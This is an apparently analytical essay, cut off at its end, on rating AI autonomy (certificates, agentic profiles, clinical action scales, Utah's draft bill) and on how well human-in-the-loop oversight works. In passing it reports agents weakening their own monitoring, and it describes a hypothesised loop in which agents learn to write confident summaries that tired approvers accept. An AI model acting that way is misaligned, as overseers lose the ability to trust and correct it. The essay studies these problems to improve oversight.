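Certifying the most permissive setting, as suggested earlier, would avoid this. But then a supervised agent and an unattended one would have the same certificate, and developers would gain nothing by choosing a cautious default. An employer could lock the setting, which would work in an office but not for a programmer at home. The certifier could also rate each setting separately and require the software to report which setting is active. This would suit Feng and colleagues' plan for other agents to read the certificates automatically, if the report is reliable.

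The mail agent would be harder to certify, because the difference between Levels 4 and 5 may be a single sentence telling it to ask when unsure, which its owner wrote and can delete. If the owner's instructions count as part of the prompt, any edit could void the certificate. If they don't, the certificate doesn't cover the rule that determines the level.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a Level 3 certificate could support a safety case because the agent will consult its user before acting in high-stakes situations. However, their definition allows the user to be another AI system, so an agent given work by another agent can consult its user at every step without involving a person. A regulator who wanted a human consulted would have to require the certificate to specify who the user is.

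## One level or a profile of several ratings

With approvals on, the coding agent is at Level 2 when rated on the user's role and at the top of the scale when rated on the model's control over the program. Both ratings can be correct, but an overseer who sees only one misses what the other describes. A profile avoids this by reporting several ratings side by side, but it takes more work to produce and often can't show which of two systems is more autonomous.

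Both levels and profiles can differ depending on whether people are rating a model, a product, one customer's installation of that product or a single action.

### Four ratings for each agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, four properties they drew from seven definitions of "agent" in computer science. They posted the framework as a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature* published it in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. They adapted their autonomy levels from the driving levels. In the table, the "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person.

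| | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task |
| 1 | Does one task alone, while the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal directly | Masters one task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control | Pursues one goal through a longer series of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
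| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Works in several fields that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with the principal overseeing the others | Balances many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most fields of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | Does every human cognitive task |

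Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. It depends on how much the agent can change and on whether the environment is simulated, mediated or physical. Developers can often reset a simulated environment. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly.

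| Environment | Observes only | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Efficacy rises by one level with each step down or to the right in the matrix, except for agents that only observe. Full control of a simulation therefore counts the same as a minor influence on physical objects. This means that one rating in the profile already combines two different things, the degree of influence and the type of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix only as a rough guide. They say that the environments may need to be weighted differently for particular uses, and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

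The matrix also has no obvious row for actions that software completes by itself. When the phone agent refunds $30, nobody has to interpret its output or carry out the payment, so the environment isn't mediated, but the agent doesn't handle physical objects either. One of the paper's own examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, raises the same difficulty. The paper places it mainly in a mediated environment but notes that it can affect the world more directly by calling other programs.

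Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring impact by empowerment, which is how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. They scale it from 0 to 1 and divide the range roughly into thirds, for minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact, but they give no evidence that important differences in risk fall at those boundaries. A program with great control over a game could score highly even if nothing outside the game changes, so the kind of environment would still matter.

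They illustrate the framework with four systems, two of them language models that are now well out of date:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

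AlphaGo chooses its moves alone, but people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a lower autonomy rating because people have to start each task and check the output. Waymo's car can handle most unexpected situations but may ask a person for help with unusual ones.

Unless the four properties are weighted, one system ranks above another only if it is rated at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. Three of the six pairs can be ranked this way. Claude ranks above ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. Waymo and Claude cannot be ranked this way because Waymo is higher on autonomy and efficacy, while Claude is higher on generality.

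The *Nature* version keeps the four properties and the same four examples, according to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report. The published version defines agents as working across "one or more" domains instead of the preprint's "multiple domains", a sensible correction because AlphaGo works in only one. It also covers safeguards in more detail. Its example is an agent that controls a power grid, misreads a voltage fluctuation and reroutes electricity several times before its supervisor has understood the first alarm. Such an agent needs complete action logs, fixed stopping conditions and an emergency shutdown.

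The published abstract also makes a stronger claim than the preprint did. The preprint offered people "the opportunity to develop governance approaches", while the published abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, offers "guidance for effective AI governance". But 凤凰网 notes that the framework is still conceptual and that nobody has settled who should draw up the profiles or decide where each level begins.

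### How weighting changes the order

The companion chatbot and the mail agent show what happens when someone wants a single ranking after all. Their profiles might look like this:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Mail agent | A.4 | E.3 | GC.2 | G.2 |

The chatbot's ratings follow those of ChatGPT-3.5 because both only produce text and can discuss almost anything. The mail agent gets A.4, assuming its owner sometimes reads the sent messages and corrects the instructions. If the owner never reads them, A.5 would be more accurate. The agent's replies can have lasting effects, for example when it promises a discount, but it does one kind of work and handles one message at a time.

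Suppose three officials each add up the four ratings. The first counts them all equally. The second worries about unattended actions, so doubles the ratings for autonomy and efficacy. The third worries about systems that reach into many parts of people's lives, so doubles the ratings for goal complexity and generality.

| | Companion chatbot | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings equal | 10 | 11 |
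| Autonomy and efficacy doubled | 14 | 18 |
| Goal complexity and generality doubled | 16 | 15 |

The first two officials rank the mail agent above the chatbot, and the third ranks the chatbot higher. A small change in one rating can also change the result. If a reviewer decides that months of nightly conversation can change a person substantially, the chatbot's efficacy rises to E.3 and the equal-weight totals tie at 11.

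None of these totals means much, because the levels are ordinal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each rating to its own kind of oversight instead of adding the ratings together. An agent at autonomy level A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. High efficacy calls for an assessment of possible harm. More complex goals make it harder to verify that an agent is doing what people wanted, and more general agents may need rules that cover several sectors.

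This is a better way to use a profile, because nobody has to decide how much generality counts as much as one level of autonomy. The mail agent would need monitoring, and the chatbot would need rules for the many subjects it can discuss. However, the companion chatbot has the same profile as ChatGPT-3.5, which people used for translation and programming, so the four ratings don't show that the companion's users may be lonely or in distress. An overseer would also need to know who the users are and what they want from the system.

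### What the rating describes

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the profile of an agent built on a given model "may vary hugely" with the agent's tools and environment. An overseer would learn little about autonomy from a rating of the model alone. A rating of the product can be too broad. For example, the AI Agent Index gives Claude Code a range that covers four out of five levels.

Rating each deployment is more precise, because one owner might let the mail agent only confirm appointments while another lets it answer everything. But deployments change, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when a modified agent has become a different one that needs a new profile. They have no rule for this and suggest reassessing each deployment regularly.

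A single deployment can have two levels of autonomy. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that acts alone on some patients' cases and only supports clinicians on the others. Rating the system at the higher level would suggest that nobody oversees the difficult cases, while the lower level would hide the cases that no clinician decides. An average would describe neither group. The phone agent has the same problem because it treats refunds below and above $50 differently.

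### A clinical scale for single actions

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose classifying each pairing of a task and an action within the workflow where it takes place. They start from clinical systems that can prepare orders, communicate with patients and begin processes with several steps. Their scale has five levels. The examples below imagine a system that helps to treat high blood pressure:

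| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | It shows the patient's recent readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a higher dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the prescription, and a doctor authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It renews prescriptions within set limits, without asking about each patient |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It adjusts the treatment over several months as readings change |

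One system could do all five, and a hospital would then record five ratings instead of one for the whole product. Each rating depends on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises that particular case. Liu and Liu supplement the level with a short profile, which records how much the system influences the decision, how far its actions extend in time and whether it can adapt the scope of its work. These details describe the arrangement but are not the main basis for its level.

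One of the scale's two important boundaries is between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out. At A1, a doctor who agrees with the advice still has to write the prescription and may notice a problem while doing so, whereas at A2 the doctor can approve a prepared prescription with one click. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit and informed authorisation for each case before the action goes ahead.

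Between A2 and A3, the system begins to act without that authorisation. People may have approved the general rules months earlier, but nobody approves this patient's prescription at the time. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the change from advice to delegated action as the critical point, and places it at Level 3 of its own scale.

A doctor who authorises prescriptions without reading them does not meet the "informed" condition of A2, but a hospital that looked only at its software would still record A2. Liu and Liu propose controls to keep human review effective, and would withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that support it fail. Here, the hospital could return the system to A1 until doctors had more time.

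On this scale, the coding agent's commands are at A2 with approvals on and usually at A3 with approvals off. The phone agent's small refunds and the mail agent's replies are at A3. Passing a larger refund to staff would be at A1 if the agent only recommended the refund, but at A2 if it filled in the payment for someone to release. The companion chatbot's replies are at A0 or A1 if they only inform or advise, and at A3 if sending them counts as an action. A3 seems closer to Liu and Liu's concern, since they list communicating with patients among the things that raise questions of delegated authority.

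Two actions at the same level of autonomy can differ in how serious they are. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, illustrates this with two tools at the same level. One summarises internal paperwork, and the other explains a trial to people deciding whether to take part. The review rates autonomy and impact separately and makes oversight depend on both. These two ratings distinguish the tools, though they leave out much of what a longer profile would contain.

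Classifying single actions can also hide how they work together. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, argue that for physical actions, people should test and govern sensing, deciding and moving as one loop. A machine that repositions a patient might choose the right movement but misjudge where the patient's arm is. Giving the machine more authority would depend on its competence, but also on whether staff could detect and stop a failure, whether they could reverse or treat its effects, and whether the harm would stay within limits.

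Neither article tests its proposal in practice. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether reviewers agree on the clinical levels and how much work the classification creates. The workload could be large, because a hospital with ten systems that each perform twenty kinds of action would have 200 ratings to keep up to date.

### The case for dimensions

Engin and Hand object to fixed categories because authority moves between people and systems. They describe a city's AI system for dispatching emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make most of the decisions and responsibility is clear. As the city uses the system more widely, the system does more in real time, and responsibility spreads among the dispatchers, the developers and the city's managers. A label assigned in the first month would not reflect this change.

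They would instead track a system on three dimensions: who makes the decisions, how far the process runs without people, and who is responsible for the results. Regulators could then set thresholds on each dimension and move them as circumstances change. One threshold is the point where people can no longer check every output and must rely on samples. Another is the point where a system goes from giving information to making decisions.

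They model this on the body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors use cut-offs of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". A person 1.75 metres tall reaches the first at about 77 kilograms. Lenders also set cut-offs for credit scores, and may raise them during a recession without changing how they calculate the scores.

The comparison is helpful, but it makes measurement in AI governance seem more reliable than it is. Any two nurses with working instruments will get nearly the same height and weight for a patient. Unlike height and weight, decision authority has no unit, and Engin and Hand acknowledge that measuring a system's position on each dimension is still a problem.

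They do suggest some indicators, such as how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. If overrides fell from 20% to 2% in a year, a hospital would have good reason to investigate, because the drop could mean that the system had improved or that doctors had stopped checking it. To find out which, the hospital could give doctors a few cases with known errors and see whether they notice.

### Why reviewers and laws still need labels

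A profile helps only if different reviewers would give a system roughly the same ratings. CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* describes an experiment in which more than 360 people used four frameworks to classify AI systems. OECD (2022) found that they were better at classifying how autonomously a system acts than how its model acquires capabilities. Adding ratings can therefore add disagreement, even when each rating concerns something important.

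Researchers don't agree on which dimensions to include either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality, Engin and Hand include accountability, and Boddy and Joseph include the rigidity of a system's preferences. Some form of independent operation is the only dimension on all three lists. A company choosing among these frameworks might pick the one that makes its product look safest.

Officials also need categories to assign legal duties, because a company either needs a licence or doesn't. Supporters of dimensions mostly accept this. Boddy and Joseph propose ceilings on agency, with different limits for different fields. Engin and Hand, who would keep categories, warn that thresholds that change too often would leave companies unsure of the rules. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 paper on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four dimensions because a single label can hide important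 differences, but it then sorts systems into low, assistant, task-based and high autonomy.

A draft bill in Utah combines a few labels with a fuller description. The state's AI policy office published it for comment in November 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of clinical AI:

- An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
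- A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before a provider has reviewed the action.
- An integrated autonomous system can make a diagnosis, give treatment or issue a prescription that no provider has meaningfully reviewed.

Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits. Hospitals would also have to record facts about every AI tool, whatever its class, including the version in use, the patients it serves, who may act on its output and who is told about failures. The class determines whether a tool needs an agreement, and the written record provides much of the information that a profile would.

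The threshold for an agreement is close to Liu and Liu's boundary between A2 and A3, since both depend on whether a person reviews each case before the system acts. Utah has no equivalent of their boundary between A1 and A2. A tool that recommends a drug and a tool that prepares the prescription for a doctor's signature would both be assistive, although the second makes it much easier for the doctor to agree without thinking. The draft could address this without adding a fourth class by requiring hospitals to record which actions a tool prepares in advance.

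## In, on and out of the loop

The most important boundary in Utah's draft bill and in Liu and Liu's clinical scale is whether a person reviews an action before it takes effect. People usually call this reviewer a "human in the loop". A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by default, and people are "out of the loop" when it acts without them. Writers use these phrases loosely. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), for example, treats "in" and "on" together as forms of real-time oversight. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a "human in the loop" can be someone who labels training examples or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

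### Three origins of the phrase

In aviation and process control, the loop is a cycle in which a controller observes a machine, acts on it and observes it again. A pilot flying by hand is part of this cycle. When the autopilot is flying, the pilot has to monitor it and step in before something goes wrong, so the job mainly requires attention. "Out of the loop" can therefore describe a state of mind. Endsley and Kiris used the phrase in 1995 for operators who lose track of an automated system and then struggle to take over.

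Engineers also use the phrases to choose a design. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends human approval for decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory. A person on the loop suits faster work, and leaving people out of the loop may suit a craft that can't regularly contact an operator.

The debate about autonomous weapons is mainly about who authorises the use of force. *Losing Humanity*, a report published in November 2012 by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, defined a person as in the loop if the weapon attacks only on a human command. A person is on the loop if the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself but the person can override it, and out of the loop if the weapon needs no human input. The report counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the person was out of the loop, or was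 nominally on the loop but supervised the weapon too little to matter.

The first version of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) appeared two days later. The 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the revision that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version inadequate and found no radical change in it.

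The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons target only equipment.

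Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, and supervised autonomous weapons with a human on the loop. It also describes a case that is hard to classify, in which a commander approves a drone strike on a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether the approval still covers each tank. A programmer who accepts a coding agent's plan faces a milder version of this problem if the agent discovers halfway through that the plan won't work.

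In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would look like.

In machine learning, the human in the loop supplies information and doesn't have to supervise or authorise anything. A person might label the examples for which a program's predictions are least certain, then repeat this after the program has learned from the labels.

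In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi observe that all three jobs now fall to the users of AI agents. A programmer who approves a command is supposed to prevent harm and authorise the action, and the agent's developer may also use the click as training data. A wrong approval can delete a database, so errors matter much more in approving commands than in labelling training data, where one wrong label among thousands hardly affects what a program learns.

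### A necessary step or a possible correction

Baum and Laux replace the image of a loop with two definitions based on cause and effect:

- A person is in the loop of a process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution.
- A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override the output, or to change the process itself.

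"By default" means "if nobody outside the process intervenes". Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They do not define "out of the loop", but it would naturally mean that neither condition holds.

Baum and Laux consider the move from approval (level 5 on the ten-level scale) to a veto (level 6) a difference in kind, not just another small increase in the machine's authority. Lengthening the veto window from a minute to a week doesn't turn a veto into an approval, because the action still goes ahead at the end of the week if nobody objects.

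Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which process one means. A car might need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for route choice. If a coding agent's process is defined as starting with the programmer's request, the programmer is in the loop for every job, even when the agent can run commands without approval, because it does nothing without a request. An evaluator interested in oversight should look at a narrower process, such as the one that starts when the agent proposes a command and ends when the command runs.

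### Three difficult cases

Suppose a programmer approves every command without reading it. The programmer is in the loop, because no command runs without their approval, but Baum and Laux would not call this oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene in order to reduce its risks substantially. In their view, oversight is always a way of being on the loop, so a careful approver is both in the loop and on it. Separating the two roles makes clear that someone who oversees nothing could satisfy a rule that merely requires a human in the loop. The separation still sounds artificial, because reading a command and refusing it feels like one job.

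*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to calculate how much a person contributes to an outcome. A programmer who approves everything would contribute nothing by such a measure, because the agent's proposals alone determine which commands run. If timing is ignored, a person in the loop can have the same responsibility as a person on the loop, so the paper warns that simple demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". A person's position is therefore a poor guide to their influence, but this doesn't refute Baum and Laux, whose distinction is about what happens when the person does nothing.

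The mail agent's owner is on the loop if they have an hour to veto each draft. If they read a good draft and let it go, they change nothing, but they would have stopped a bad one, and Baum and Laux count this watchfulness as a large part of oversight. If the owner sleeps through the hour, they are still on the loop by definition, because they could have intervened, but they aren't overseeing anything. If they had only half a second, they wouldn't be on the loop for that email. Baum and Laux say the same of a driver during emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct.

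In the third case, people review samples after the fact. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Their job included giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. They were on the loop "asynchronously", meaning they could improve later answers but not the one they were reading. For most of the term their feedback did not change the assistant at all, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first and used it to update the assistant only once. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating but did not remove that doubt.

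Sampling also misses most individual errors. Suppose one conversation in 200 contains a serious mistake, and the tutors read 40 random conversations a week and recognise every mistake they see. They have an 18% chance of finding at least one in a given week (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) and a 91% chance over 12 weeks. They will probably discover a recurring fault, but only after some students have received wrong answers.

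Baum and Laux also count people as on the loop if they set limits beforehand and can revise them after seeing the results. With that addition, the test systems come out as follows:

| | Person | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Phone agent, refund up to $50 | Shop manager | On the loop, through the limit and later checks |
| Phone agent, larger refund | Member of staff | In the loop |
| Coding agent, approvals on | Programmer | In the loop for commands |
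| Coding agent, approvals off | Programmer | On the loop, in real time if watching and otherwise through later review |
| Mail agent | Owner | On the loop, through the instructions and later review |
| Companion chatbot | Company staff | On the loop, but only through changes to the chatbot |

Nobody in the table is out of the loop, but no overseer can stop a small refund, an email or a chatbot's reply before it takes effect. The term "on the loop" is therefore too broad to be useful unless we also say when the person can intervene.

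### What effective oversight requires

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They list three conditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. The examples show how each could fail when the coding agent asks to run a script:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The overseer has the relevant information in time | The prompt gives the script's name but not its contents |
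| The overseer notices the warning signs | The line that deletes files is deep inside a long script |
| The overseer interprets them correctly | The programmer doesn't know that the folder holds the only copy of the data |
| The overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act | The programmer is junior and afraid to delay a release |
| A workable intervention exists | The script is already running, and stopping it would leave the data half changed |

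Oversight fails if any of the five conditions isn't met. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice they aren't independent. A tight deadline, for instance, leaves less time to read and makes people less willing to refuse.

Someone can therefore have full authority and still be useless as an overseer. The mail agent's owner can change anything, but learns of a bad reply too late. An employee who approves large refunds can reject any of them, but might see only the amount and not what the customer said. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

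Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. These trials suggest that the template helps people find gaps in their plans, but they did not test whether oversight designed this way prevents more harm.

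### How agents could make people worse overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agents undermine several of these conditions at once. Their first point is that to supervise an agent properly, a user would have to follow its reasoning, plans, tool calls and exchanges with other agents, which often appear faster than anyone can read. This is plausible given how agents work, but the evidence on how people cope comes largely from interviews. Developers told Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) that they take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its plan and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

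Agents may also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, but the evidence for this approval fatigue is thin. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite an Anthropic engineering post, an anonymously written website on coding patterns, and a working paper. To show that the work is tedious, they rely partly on a blogger who found it "stultifying" and an anonymous Reddit user. Anthropic's approval rates are consistent with approval fatigue but don't establish it, for the reasons given earlier.

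Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, has much better experimental support. Green and Chen (2019) found that showing people an algorithm's risk scores could make their decisions worse and less fair. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think for themselves first, although they liked such designs less. People in these experiments judged only single recommendations. A long series of connected actions is probably harder to judge.

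Finally, people lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors at several centres became worse at detecting growths in colonoscopies done without AI after they had started using it. The study was observational, so the decline may have had another cause. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay resembles supervising an agent even less than performing a colonoscopy does. Baum and Laux describe a subtler loss, in which a clinician has worked with a warning system for so long that their own sense of danger comes partly from the system. The clinician can still override the system but can no longer check it fully independently.

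The argument extends one that Bainbridge made in 1983. When a machine handles the routine work, its operator takes over only in rare and difficult cases. These demand the most skill, but the operator no longer gets the routine practice that would maintain that skill. Baum and Laux add that moving a person from in the loop to on the loop can make the job harder, because the person has to stay alert without taking part. Bainbridge's paper was an analysis, not an experiment, and the dispute over the nuclear simulator shows that later experiments haven't settled how far the paper's argument applies to experienced professionals.

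Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi sum up their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence on skills supports a narrower claim, that people may get worse at a task after using AI to do it. This could affect a programmer who supervises an agent while using it to do the work. A company could help its overseers keep their skills by having them regularly do the work by hand, which is one of the remedies Mitchell and her colleagues recommend. None of the studies above tracked overseers of agents over months to find out whether they catch fewer errors.

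The paper also describes a feedback loop that would make matters worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Experiments show that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but the full loop is still a hypothesis.

### Three opposing views

Some people think these effects are modest and that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The experienced Claude Code users who approved less and interrupted more may already have adapted. Mitchell and her colleagues also rely on self-reports and the essay study,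 which can't show whether the effects will last.

Others expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, and recommend letting users review related changes together instead of one at a time. But they point out that people rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long shift. So they also want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff and plant known errors to check whether reviewers notice them. Users are more willing to reject plans than single commands, which suggests that presentation matters a good deal, so better tools may achieve more than Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi allow.

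The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can reliably make AI systems do what people want. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that nobody has shown developers can do this yet, and that current rules require oversight now. OpenAI's reports of agents weakening their own monitoring support the first point. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving the ratings are tired or too trusting. This argument depends on the unproven feedback loop, and it applies less to systems that learn from other AI models' ratings, although they see the use of such ratings as a further reason not to count on human feedback to correct problems.

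Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose keeping people involved despite approval fatigue and making their work easier to do well. Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion and made auto mode the default, which moved the programmer from in the loop to on the loop. Researchers could compare the two approaches by planting the same harmful commands in long coding sessions and counting how many are caught by auto mode's reviewing model, by programmers with ordinary prompts, and by programmers with the breaks and grouped reviews that the paper recommends.

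## Whether a human can be in the loop of a live conversation

A programmer can take a minute to read a command before approving it. Someone talking to a chatbot expects an answer at once, which suggests that nobody could approve the chatbot's replies in the same way. The argument has four premises:

1. A person is in the loop only if a reply cannot take effect without that person's contribution.
2. A reply takes effect when the user hears or reads it.
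3. The pause before a reply is too short for another person to review it.
4. That leaves the user, who is also the person the reply affects, and who may lack the knowledge or the state of mind to oversee it.

If all four are true, a live chatbot has no human in the loop, or at least none who can oversee it.

The first premise is Baum and Laux's definition. A chatbot that only answers needs a message from the user first, but as with the coding agent's commands, oversight concerns a narrower process, from when the model has produced a reply to when the reply has its effect. The user's only part in this process is to read the reply, and nobody can decide whether to take in a sentence after reading it.

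The second premise is true of only some effects. A cruel remark hurts as the user reads it, but other effects come later, and the later they come, the more time somebody has to prevent them. For example, a wrong dose does harm only when the user takes it, and a promised refund costs the shop nothing until someone pays it.

### How long people wait for an answer

In conversation, the gap between speakers is usually about 200 milliseconds, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). Preparing even one word takes at least 600 milliseconds, so people must start planning their answer while the other person is still talking. A reviewer can't start early, because there is nothing to review until the model has produced a reply. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, 200 milliseconds is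 also about as fast as people can react to a signal they expect, so a reviewer could barely press a button in that time.

The gap between turns varies by language. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises a study of yes-or-no questions in ten languages, in which Japanese speakers answered fastest and Danish speakers slowest. *Expanded transition spaces* reports a longer average for Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages with an average of 0.06 seconds.

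Machines are slower than people in live conversation. *SPEARBench* (2026) compared speech models with people. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) timed three phone agents that negotiate freight prices.

| Who answers | Typical gap in seconds |
|---|---|
| Japanese speakers | 0.01 |
| Speakers of ten languages, on average | 0.21 |
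| Danish speakers | 0.47 |
| Garrwa speakers | 0.75 |
| People in SPEARBench | 0.74 |
| Speech models in SPEARBench | 0.96 to 2.7 |
| Freight agents | 2.4 to 3.1 |

The studies measured different kinds of exchange, so small differences between their results mean little. The result for the phone agents also depends on where the gap is measured. OpenAI advertises a gap of 0.8 seconds for the model behind the fastest agent, but a listener waited 2.4 seconds, mostly because the sound had to travel to OpenAI's servers and back.

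Even three seconds would not be enough for a reviewer. At 240 words a minute, reading a 60-word reply takes 15 seconds, and the reviewer still has to think about it.

Delaying a spoken reply that long would also change what it conveys. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 0.7 seconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, and that listeners expect this. In one recorded call, a man asked whether somebody would be in the office on Monday, heard nothing for two seconds and answered his own question, "Probably not." A caller who asks the phone agent for a refund could likewise assume the answer was no while a reviewer was still reading. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) notes that people interrupt slow voice systems more often or lose interest in them. The third premise therefore holds for speech.

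In a live text conversation, a human can have time to review a chatbot's messages before the user sees them. Members of Alan, a French health insurer, can message a doctor through an app, and *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports that the doctors took a median of 4.8 minutes to reply. A company could hold a chatbot's messages for that long while somebody read them, and the conversation would be no slower than one with a doctor.

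The obstacle for text is the cost of reviewers' time. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that users of Therabot, a chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, sent an average of 260 messages each during the trial. If each reply took 30 seconds to review, a single user would need more than two hours of a reviewer's time, some of it in the middle of the night. A clinic might pay for that, but a free app with millions of users probably would not. Waiting can also be harmful in itself, because a user who writes that she can't go on would get no answer for several minutes.

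### Holding back the advice but not the conversation

A reviewer doesn't have to approve every sentence if the dangerous ones can wait. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this idea with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. Their version, g-AMIE, works as follows:

1. The chatbot asks about the patient's symptoms and history, but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment.
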